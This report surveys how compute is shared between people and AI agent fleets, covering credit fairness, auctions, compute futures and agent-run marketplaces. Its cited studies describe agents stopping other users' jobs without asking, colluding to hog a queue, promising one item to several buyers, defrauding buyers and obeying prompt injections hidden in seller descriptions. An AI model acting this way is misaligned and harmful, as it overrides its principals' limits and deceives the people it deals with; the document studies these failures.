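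A floor that is too large leaves units idle while a long queue of agents waits. If it is too small, or agents give it back too slowly, direct users wait despite the floor. Background jobs that restart repeatedly without finishing are a sign that interruptions come faster than agents can save their work.

### Declared urgency

A scheduler could do more good if it were told which jobs were urgent. Zachariadis and colleagues tested this with 500 simulated jobs, each with a deadline and a scientific value. A planner with full information finished all of them on time and preserved all 2,388 units of value. Three rules that scheduled jobs as they arrived finished about 340 on time and preserved about two-thirds of the value, although jobs waited roughly half as long on average. Two of these rules took deadlines or value into account, but they had no information about jobs still to come.

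Zachariadis and colleagues warn that asking users how urgent their jobs are invites exaggeration. They recommend a pilot with both honest and strategic users, since their simulations did not include users who misreport urgency. The ten people who answered the project's survey, all of whom run, support or fund research computing, reported that users already systematically ask for more running time than their jobs need.

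An agent loses little by exaggerating, so it can label every request urgent if that gets its work done sooner. When most requests carry the top label, the scheduler can't use it to tell which are more urgent. A provider can limit use of the label, for example by letting each principal mark five requests a day as urgent, or charge for urgency through prices or auctions.

### Credits for lending idle capacity

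Max-min fairness does not take earlier rounds into account. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) illustrates this with three members of a pool who each own 1 unit per round. Two of them want 2 units in each of three rounds. The third wants nothing in the first two rounds and 6 units in the last. All three want 6 units in total, but max-min sharing in each round gives them 4, 4 and 1, so the third member gets nothing back for the capacity it lent in the first two rounds.

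Credit fairness requires that the allocations be consistent with some set of credit balances that start at zero. A member's balance may rise only when they use less than they own, and fall only when they use more. Members must earn at least one credit for each unit they leave that others use. The total number of credits cannot grow. Members without debts can always have as much as they own, while debtors may get less, by up to the amount they owe. No member may receive more than their own units plus their balance while another member who wants more is still below that level.

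Zahedi and Freeman's mechanism, LendRecoup, meets these conditions. In each round it does the following:

1. If there is enough for everyone, all members get what they ask for.
2. If not, it caps each request at what the member owns plus their balance, or at zero if the debt is larger.
3. If the capped requests still exceed capacity, it divides capacity in proportion to what members own, up to the caps. If something is left over, it goes to members who have received least so far relative to what they own.
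4. Each balance changes by the units the member owns minus the units received.

After two rounds of the example, each borrower owes 1 credit and the lender has 2. In the last round, each borrower's cap is therefore 0 and the lender's is 3, so the lender gets all 3 units, and everyone ends with a total of 3 units.

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can be credit-fair, treat all members alike, waste nothing and be strategyproof. In their counterexample, a member who needs 1 unit in the first round claims to need none. The credit this earns brings an extra half unit in the second round and an extra whole unit in the fifth, so the member's total rises from 4 to 4.5. LendRecoup guarantees only that a lie brings no gain within the same round.

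That guarantee may be enough for people who don't know what they will need tomorrow. It is weaker against agents, because an owner who schedules their work in advance knows quite well when it will need capacity. Multiple accounts are another weakness. In the original setting members bring their own machines, but a subscription service that gives every new account a share would reward users for opening several, and a user in debt could open a new account with a balance of zero.

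Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 members over 500 rounds, with demand taken from a Google cluster. LendRecoup left nobody worse off than if they had kept to their own machines. Karma, an earlier credit scheme, left about 36% of members worse off, though none lost more than about 4%. But Karma produced more equal totals. After adjusting for what each member owned, its worst-off member got 39% as much as the best-off, compared with 26% under LendRecoup and 8% under max-min sharing that ignores past rounds.

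Credits fail when many members want their capacity back at once, for example when everyone who lent overnight returns at nine in the morning. Operators would then see large balances that members can't spend when they need to. Some facilities make allocations expire, including DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists, which cancels unused credits every quarter, according to Zachariadis and colleagues. This prevents hoarding but gives users a reason to run unnecessary jobs in the last week of each quarter.

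### What agents do with shared capacity

Quotas limit how much each agent may use, but agents often choose for themselves which server to try and when. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to complete it on either of two simulated servers. Server B could complete two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds and then came back able to complete six, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as down. In one set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, adding a 69-word note explaining that A might recover cut missed deadlines from 61% to 7%.

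The main test began with nine jobs left and one round to go, and the researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request at A. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the group completes

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2) jobs

Seven agents at server A and two at server B would complete eight jobs. But in four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so B was mostly idle and the groups completed about six jobs. The fifth model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed an average of 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, the groups would have averaged 7.4 jobs.

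Each agent that chose A could have done better by switching, because it had a 6 in 9 chance of service alongside eight others at A and was certain of a place at B. But agents with the same model and information tend to make the same choice. When the researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, with no instructions for using it, the average rose from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving the whole group the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.1. Different numbers barely helped Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but Haiku reached 7.5 with an explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and the rest to A.

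The loss disappeared when only six jobs were left or when the agents had one more round. A provider that assigns requests to servers itself also avoids the loss. The problem is most likely where agents choose between services or decide when to retry. In those cases, a random delay for each agent would have the same effect as the numbers. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports similar crowding on two simulated roads after all agents received the same warning.

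When a whole organisation shares one quota, its members' agents have to divide it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers, each with an agent, who shared a token budget for one night. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. Over 25 scenarios with Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

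Many agents in the larger groups never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without asking, about four to seven times a night. Total scores were usually higher on nights with such interference, so a manager who looked only at output would not notice it. Adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped groups of every size, and groups of four and eight then did better than a single agent.

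This behaviour seems to be worst when resources are scarce. In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents preserved a shared energy reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed, and overdrew it when it could not. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm a group depends on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents.

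Agents can also exploit a queue's rules. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents A, B and C queue for one chip. Their jobs needed 30 hours in total, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front at no charge. In four of six trials A moved C to the front, and it never moved B. When C did the same for A, the two of them used all the cheap hours and B could not finish.

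With an $80 fee for each use, the alliance broke up after one exchange. A finished its job and C finished half of its own. The fee stopped two agents from taking all the cheap hours, but B still could not afford to start, because its first stage took six hours and only four cheap hours remained.

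## Sharing compute by price and auction

Charging for compute gives owners a reason not to mark every job as urgent, because exaggerating urgency costs them money. It also moves compute towards whoever will pay most, and an owner whose agents earn revenue can usually outbid someone who wants help writing a letter.

Both effects appear in the shared pool once its requests have dollar values. The provider still has 100 units an hour. Each of the 80 direct users wants 1 unit, and each of the four owners has 50 agents that want 1 unit apiece. Suppose a direct user would pay up to $0.50 for a unit and an owner up to $0.80.

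### Posted prices, tiers and spot capacity

With a posted price, the provider sets a price per unit and sells to anyone who pays it until the units run out. At $0.40, all 280 requests come in, and the order of arrival again decides who gets served. At $0.60, the direct users drop out, but the agents still want 200 units. At $0.85, nobody buys and all 100 units sit idle. The right price here is $0.80, and the provider has to guess it again whenever demand changes.

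A flat price per token has some support in theory. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models buyers who differ in what they will pay, how much work they have and how much they mind waiting. In this model, the most profitable price per task does not depend on how many tasks a buyer brings. But a single price can't separate hurried buyers from patient ones. Buyers sort themselves if the seller offers a fast and a slow tier on different hardware. In the paper's calculations for clusters of eight Nvidia chips, two tiers earned the seller 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier, though some of that profit may come at buyers' expense.

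Price tiers help direct users when agents' work can wait. Suppose a unit costs $0.45 in the evening and $0.20 at night, and delaying a job until night lowers its value by only $0.05. An owner gains $0.35 by running the job in the evening and $0.55 by waiting, so owners run their fleets at night and all 80 direct users get their units in the evening. If the agents are answering customers live, the work can't wait, so the owner pays the evening price and competes with direct users.

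Spot capacity is even cheaper because the seller may take it back at short notice. At three in the morning, with ten direct users awake, the provider could sell 90 spare units to agents at $0.10 an hour each. An agent that loses ten minutes of every hour to interruptions pays $0.12 per useful hour. Spot sales protect people only if people hold the firm claim and agents hold the interruptible one. A provider that sells firm contracts to fleet owners and serves its free users from whatever remains gives agents priority over people.

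### Uniform-price auctions

An auction uses bids to find the price. In a uniform-price auction, buyers bid for each unit they want, the seller accepts the highest bids until capacity runs out, and every winner pays the same price, often the highest losing bid. In the pool, 100 of the agents' bids win at $0.80 and the direct users get nothing.

When every winner pays the highest losing bid, a buyer who wants one unit can safely bid its true value, because the bid affects whether they win but not what they then pay. A buyer who wants several units can do better by hiding some of that demand. Suppose two slots on a server are for sale. A fleet owner values one slot at $10 and a second at $8, and two other people, who want one slot each, value it at $7 and $5. If everyone bids honestly, the owner wins both slots at $7 each and gains $4 ($18 in value minus $14 paid). If the owner bids for only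 one slot, the price falls to $5 and the owner gains $5 ($10 minus $5).

The trick happens to help one of the people, who now gets a slot too. But the slots produce $17 of value instead of $18, and the seller's revenue falls from $14 to $10.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction

In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, a winner pays the value that its win denies to others. It runs as follows:

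1. Buyers report what one slot, and any further slots, would be worth to them.
2. The seller chooses the division with the highest reported total. In the example, giving both slots to the fleet yields $18, giving one to the fleet and one to the person who bid $7 yields $17, and giving both to the people yields $12.
3. For each winner, the seller works out how much better the others would have done if that winner had bid nothing. The winner pays the difference.

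Without the fleet, the two people would get slots worth $7 + $5 = $12. With the fleet, they get none, so the owner pays $12 and gains $6. Bidding for only one slot would cut the payment to $5 and the gain to $5, so the owner no longer benefits from hiding demand.

The same holds for any buyer, whose gain works out as

gain = own value + others' value − the others' best total without this buyer

The buyer's bid cannot change the last term. The other two terms add up to the total value of the division, which the seller maximises according to the bids. A false bid can therefore only move the seller away from the division that is best for the buyer.

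The auction is efficient and truthful, but the two people lose $12 of value and the seller collects $12. The two people get nothing unless the seller shares the revenue, and how the seller shares it affects the bidding. If the seller pays each person what they bid, someone who values a slot at $5 can bid $7.90, still lose to the fleet, and collect $7.90. This raises the fleet owner's bill to $14.90.

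Splitting the revenue equally weakens this incentive. With two recipients, the same false bid would raise each person's share from $6 to $7.45, but with 80 the liar would gain less than four cents. The seller can remove the incentive entirely by paying people from auctions they did not bid in.

VCG also measures value in dollars, so the seller can't tell whether a person who bids $7 wants the slot only mildly or needs it badly and has only $7. Bidders can also gain by colluding, and sometimes by identity splitting. Suppose a film studio replaces the two people and will pay $12 for both slots, but nothing for one. Bidding under one name, the fleet owner wins and pays $12. If the owner instead bids $10 for one slot under one name and $8 for the other under a second name, the seller treats the names as separate bidders and subtracts each one's bid from $12 to work out what the other owes. The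 payments are then 12 − 8 = $4 and 12 − 10 = $2, for a total of $6.

### Auctions for model inference

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applies VCG to the queue for a language model. According to the paper, most major providers sell priority in two or three fixed-price tiers, which give users little ability to indicate how urgent a request is. In the paper's auction, users bid what it would be worth to them to move a request from the back of a batch to the front, and a place halfway along is valued at half the bid. Losing bidders wait longer but still get an answer, provided the queue clears.

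If three users bid 6, 4 and 2 cents, their requests run in that order. If the top bidder had bid nothing, the other two would each have moved up one place. Moving up is worth half of each one's bid, or 2 cents and 1 cent, so the top bidder pays 3 cents. The middle bidder pays 1 cent for delaying the last bidder, who pays nothing.

A server can reuse cached work by handling requests with the same opening text one after another, but a queue sorted strictly by bids breaks these groups up. In tests, that increased average delay by as much as twelve times. Harris and colleagues therefore keep each group together and rank groups by their average bid. Their auction achieved about 80% of the value of the strict ordering. Compared with an equally cache-friendly order that ignored bids, it raised total value by 12% to 18.6% when the requests' values were independent, and by up to 100% when they were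 not. The average delay before the first word hardly changed.

Ranking by average could hurt direct users, though. Suppose ten people use the same chat app, so their requests share the app's opening instructions. Nine of them bid nothing and one, with an urgent question, bids 10 cents. The group's average bid is 1 cent, so a fleet whose agents bid 2 cents each goes ahead of all ten, including the urgent user who outbid every agent.

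Truthful bidding is also best only within a single batch. A user with a monthly budget who bids full value every time may have nothing left by the middle of the month. Harris and colleagues add an automatic bidder that multiplies all of a user's values by one factor, which it adjusts as spending runs ahead of or behind the budget. Over *T* auctions, its total shortfall against the best policy in hindsight grows no faster than √*T*, so the average shortfall per auction shrinks towards zero. Budgets still affect who goes first. If a user is bidding at 30% of value, their bid for a request worth 10 cents is 3 cents, which loses to a richer user who bids the full value of a 4-cent request.

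In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), providers bid to answer queries. The cheapest provider that meets a quality threshold answers the query and receives the second-lowest bid. If three suitable providers have costs of 2, 3 and 5 cents, the cheapest wins and receives 3 cents, so it gains nothing by overstating its cost. Margins in the tests ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality threshold. This kind of auction can protect users from overcharging, but less so when the cheapest provider has no close rival.

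### Compute exchanges and futures

Outside any one provider's auction, the going price of compute is hard to see. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, raised this problem in its August 2026 *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. According to Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, the CFTC's preliminary view is that private contracts account for most of the market's value.

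A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. A clinic that expects to rent a chip for 700 hours in March might buy a contract at $2 an hour. If the rent has risen to $3 by then, the clinic pays $700 more for the chip and receives $700 from the contract. Because the contract settles in cash, it does not guarantee the clinic a chip if other customers have already rented them all.

CME Group (2026), which runs some of the largest futures exchanges, planned to launch contracts on 5 October that would track the hourly rent of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. Each contract would represent a month's rent. In August, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained about the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The launch slipped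 because CME did not have approval in time (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The regulator extended its review to 9 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). On 18 November, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) still described other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, as seeking approval.

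The regulator has reason to be careful. Some price indexes rely partly on rates that providers post themselves. Suppose one provider's posted rate makes up a fifth of an index, and the provider also holds 1,000 contracts on the index, each for 700 hours. If it raises its rate by $1 an hour, the index rises by 20 cents and the provider makes $140,000, even if no customer ever pays the new rate. Compute also can't be stored, so last night's unused chip-hours can't ease a shortage today the way stored grain can ease a bad harvest.

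Lack of standardisation is another obstacle. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) notes that a contract could be based on rented chips or on the tokens a model processes, and that the CFTC thinks standard terms would probably be needed first. Even then, a hedge would be inexact because rents differ by chip, location and rental terms.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a better financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get access. Compute futures could make a university's computing costs easier to predict. The benefit is less direct for people with a $20 subscription, and depends on whether the provider uses its own hedges to keep the price steady.

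### Who gets the value in the shared pool

Even with an accurate price, the direct users in the pool get no compute, because the fleets win all 100 units, worth $80. With four owners competing, the uniform-price and VCG auctions both charge $0.80 a unit, so the provider collects $80.

If the provider reserves a floor of 60 units for direct users, all 100 units together are worth 60 × $0.50 + 40 × $0.80 = $62. The floor costs $18, or $0.30 for each unit that moves from an agent to a person. The provider bears this cost if it charges direct users $0.50. If it gives them the 60 units free, it loses $48 in revenue.

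Alternatively, the provider could give each of the 84 principals an equal share of 1.19 units and let them trade. Since a unit is worth more to the fleets, the direct users sell their whole shares at $0.80 a unit and receive about $0.95 each, nearly twice what a unit was worth to them. The total stays at $80. An auction whose revenue the provider divides equally among all 84 gives the same result.

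A mixed rule lets people sell only part of their share. If each direct user has to keep 0.75 units for personal use, direct users keep 60 units in total, the same as under the floor, and each can sell the remaining 0.44 units for $0.35.

| Rule | Units direct users get | Total value of the units | Cash to each direct user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, provider keeps the revenue | 0 | $80 | $0 |
| Floor of 60 units, auction for the rest | 60 | $62 | $0 |
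| Equal shares, fully tradable | 0 | $80 | $0.95 |
| Equal shares, 0.75 units not for sale | 60 | $62 | $0.35 |

The case for trading gets stronger if people's needs differ. Suppose ten of the 80 direct users have a deadline tonight and value a unit at $3. An auction gives those ten a unit each and the other 90 units to the fleets, for a total value of $102. A floor that hands out its 60 units by lottery leaves some of the ten without a unit and yields about $81. But the ten can win units at auction only if they have the cash. With tradable shares, they can keep the unit they already own.

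A commercial provider has little reason to give away $80 of capacity every hour, so equal shares suit a university cluster or a public computing service better. Any payment per participant also encourages users to register under several identities to collect more.

### Equal budgets for everyone's agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each user the same amount of a special agent currency, which the users' agents would use to bid for computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue. They build on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction among people with equal means as a model of a just distribution. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

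Suppose every principal in the shared pool gets 100 credits an hour, and unspent credits expire. An owner running 50 agents gets no extra credits. The price settles at 20 credits per unit, so each direct user buys the 1 unit they want and each owner buys 5. Max-min fairness produced the same division when each principal counted as one claimant.

Once people can sell credits for dollars, the owners buy them up, because a unit is worth $0.80 to an owner. The result is the same as with tradable shares, with the fleets getting all the compute and each person ending up with $0.95. Tomašev and colleagues use the word "permeability" for how much events in the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A separate currency reduces permeability, and they hope this would also keep a sudden crash among fast-trading agents from spreading. They accept that a fully sealed agent economy would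 be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They also stress that permeability depends on many people's choices and no single actor controls it. For example, even if a provider bans the sale of credits, an owner can still pay a direct user to run the fleet's jobs from that user's account.

Tomašev and colleagues themselves doubt that equal budgets would offset unequal skill, since a more capable agent may bid better or get more out of what it buys. If a unit costs 10 credits at night and 25 in the evening, an agent that has learned the pattern can wait until night and buy 10 units with 100 credits, while one that buys immediately in the evening gets 4. The second agent's user would prefer the first user's share, so the allocation fails the envy test even though both started with the same budget. Direct users tend to be in the weaker position because they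 want their answers right away.

The same currency could direct compute towards public goals such as fighting pandemics or climate change, an idea that Tomašev and colleagues take from earlier work on "mission economies". In the pool, a public body might grant a vaccine project 2,000 extra credits. If everyone spends all they have, the price rises to 104 credits per unit and the project gets about 19 units. Each owner's share falls from 5 units to 0.96, and each direct user's from 1 to 0.96. Nearly all of the project's compute therefore comes from the other fleets, though a larger grant would further reduce what people get. Tomašev and colleagues list existing criticisms of such missions, including that officials pick winners and that progress on one goal can damage another. They add that agents may find ways to collect the reward without doing the work.

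### Whether machines could price people out

The fleets outbid people in the pool because a unit is worth more to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would happen if machines could outbid people throughout the economy. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the transcript of a lecture by Korinek, describes how land was the scarce input for most of history, while labour was plentiful. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input, but AI could make it plentiful again if machines that do people's work can be produced in any number.

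If a machine can do someone's job, an employer won't pay that person more than the machine costs to run, and Korinek (2021) points out that this may be less than it costs to live. Total output still grows, and owners put their earnings into more machines. People and machines both need land and energy. If the supply of these is fixed, the growing number of machines drives up their price, so people's wages buy less. Korinek and Stiglitz call this result the "Return of Scarcity" (quoted in *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*) and find that the gains go to whoever owns the scarce inputs.

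A person might earn $2,000 a month and spend $800 of it on rent, food and power. If those prices triple and the wage stays the same, these essentials will take $2,400 a month, which is more than the person earns, even if software and entertainment have become almost free.

None of this requires machines to want anything. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models people and machines as two populations that supply labour, consume goods and grow according to how much they get. The mathematics is the same whether the machines pursue goals or just multiply when inputs allow. Human owners can hold all the money, as they do with the fleets in the pool.

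The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that machines can replace most labour, that the inputs both sides need are fixed, that most people live on wages, and that governments do nothing. The second assumption is doubtful for compute, since Epoch AI expected capacity to more than triple each year. Energy supply can also grow, though more slowly, while the supply of land can hardly grow at all.

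People who own part of the scarce input would gain from the machines' demand. If the value of a unit to the fleets doubles to $1.60, each direct user with an equal share receives $1.90 instead of $0.95. Someone with no share only faces a higher price.

Another reply is that, by comparative advantage, people can specialise in the work where their disadvantage is smallest and trade, even if machines are better at everything. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a person needs a certain amount of food and space to stay alive. Trade may leave people with some work, but that work isn't guaranteed to pay enough for food and space.

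Korinek and Stiglitz propose taxation as a remedy. Because nobody can make more land, a government could tax landowners' gains without reducing the supply, and use the money to leave everyone better off. This works less well for chips, because companies have to build them. A tax on the income from chips would discourage companies from building more, and could prolong the shortage that made chips so profitable.

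## Running a marketplace where agents trade for people

In a market for compute, the outcome depends largely on how much each buyer can pay. When people send agents to haggle over used bikes or restaurant meals, the outcome also depends on how well the agents negotiate. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bike and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their agents settle how to divide the $40 gain. A buyer with a weak agent may pay $75 and still be pleased with the bike.

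### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such a market with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100, which it later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had earned or spent.

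The agents traded for a week in the office's Slack. Software picked an agent at random for each turn, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language and never checked with their owners before agreeing to a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people in each. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where more than 500 items were listed and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

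Each person's items and instructions stayed the same, so Anthropic could compare how the same person fared with each model. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
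| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item cost $12, so these price differences are large. The average participant in the real market sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At the rates in the table, someone with Haiku would have ended the week about $14 worse off than someone with Opus, on roughly $58 of sales and $58 of purchases. In one pair of markets, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

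The price estimates may be somewhat too high because the agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic notes that Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, so part of it probably reflects differences in the items sold.

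Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found an effect of around $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less either. People chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which prompting strategies did affect how agents performed.

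### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets, still without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

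The sample is too small to prove that people can't tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result, and the satisfaction scores are compatible with a true advantage for Opus of up to about 0.7 points. But a survey used as a safeguard has to detect losses reliably, and this one didn't, even though participants could compare all four results side by side. An ordinary customer sees only one result, so someone who paid $75 for a bike doesn't find out that another agent would have got it for $55.

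A marketplace could therefore see steady satisfaction scores while one group of customers pays more on every purchase. Most of that money goes to the person on the other side of the deal, so the total value of trade may look healthy too. The experiment assigned the weaker model by lottery, but in a real marketplace people with less money would be more likely to use a cheap or free agent, so the losses would fall mainly on them.

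The dollar amounts may not apply elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues they would meet again, and one told Claude it was important to seem "nice and not a haggler". Agents working for businesses would probably bargain harder. Some of the mistakes would also matter more among strangers. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one they already had, and another made up a story about moving into a new home. Even so, 46% said they would pay for such a service, though only 52 of the 69 participants completed the survey.

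### Magentic Marketplace

Anthropic's experiment couldn't show how close the agents came to the best possible deals, because nobody knew exactly what the items were worth to their buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market where those values were known. The larger version had an agent for each of 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive proposals and pay.

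Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as

gain = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the requested items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. For example, a customer might want a dish that costs $11 on average, from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the customer gets it for $10 at a restaurant with both, they gain $22 − $10 = $12. If they get it for $8 at a restaurant without live music, they lose $8 because fit is 0. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

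When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the leading companies' models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, because they asked about the extras.

Showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more businesses that don't fit, which makes one of those more likely to reply first.

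Sellers who replied first had a large advantage. Agents accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, although in the smallest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). A person in a hurry might sensibly take the first acceptable offer too, but if nearly every customer's agent does so, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

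The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented happy customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions in text so that an agent would follow them as if they came from its owner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 was nearly as robust, and so was Gemini 2.5 Flash except against the strongest injections in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions, and they also paid more to businesses that used the other tricks. People with cheaper agents may therefore lose money to deception as well as to hard bargaining.

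### Which weaknesses persist

Newer models still differ in how well they bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a September follow-up, employees from six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 above Grok 4.20 and both far above the older GPT-4o-mini. The order stayed the same when the researchers removed the other side's words and left only its structured moves. The stronger models' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the offers they make and accept, rather than from interpreting what the other side says.

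An agent's knowledge of its customer can matter more than its bargaining skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 2,160 simulated supply-chain negotiations with nine models, and the division of the gains varied with the model's developer. In Project Swap, however, poor information about owners' preferences did more damage than poor trading. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A few more minutes of questions might have helped some participants more than a better model would have.

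First offers also sway models newer than those Bansal and colleagues tested, at least in related settings. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that the final price in negotiations between frontier models still depended heavily on the opening proposal. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Later offers stayed close to the first one, and prices settled at the competitive level less reliably than in human markets. Neither study repeated the original test, in which agents chose among proposals that arrived one after another, so the 10 to 30 times figure may not hold for current models.

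Evidence is mixed on whether agents favor options listed first. In Magentic Marketplace, the frontier models chose about equally often from the first, second and third search results. But the shopping agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) picked the first-listed option in 56.3% of trials. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also puts a dollar value on marketing cues. For example, if an agent is as likely to buy an $11 kettle with a "bestseller" label as the same kettle for $10 without one, the label is worth $1 to the seller. Agents responded to some cues and ignored others, and their responses didn't simply match people's.

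### Broken promises and private information

An agent can also get its owner a good price by making promises it can't keep. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and goods from a sample of eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, they gave one of five models control of 20 agents and continued the simulation for another week. They told the agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models still tried to promise a single item to more than one buyer. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, without asking agents to break any rules, these attempts rose from 71 to 107 across all runs.

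When Wang and colleagues also told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through with an unavailable item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The increase was much larger for GPT-5.4 (13.9% to 55.5%) than for GPT-5.5 (13.1% to 16.2%). Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week per agent, mostly from goods the sellers had never owned. The platform's records showed little of this, since it counted 83% of agreed deals as completed, compared with 86% under ordinary instructions.

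Buyers' agents don't reliably protect their owners from fraud. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for expert services, where the customer can't judge how much work the job requires, as with many car repairs. GPT-5.1 agents acting as experts defrauded buyers' agents, which chose mostly by price. In markets without repeat dealings, trade broke down unless sellers were liable for what they provided.

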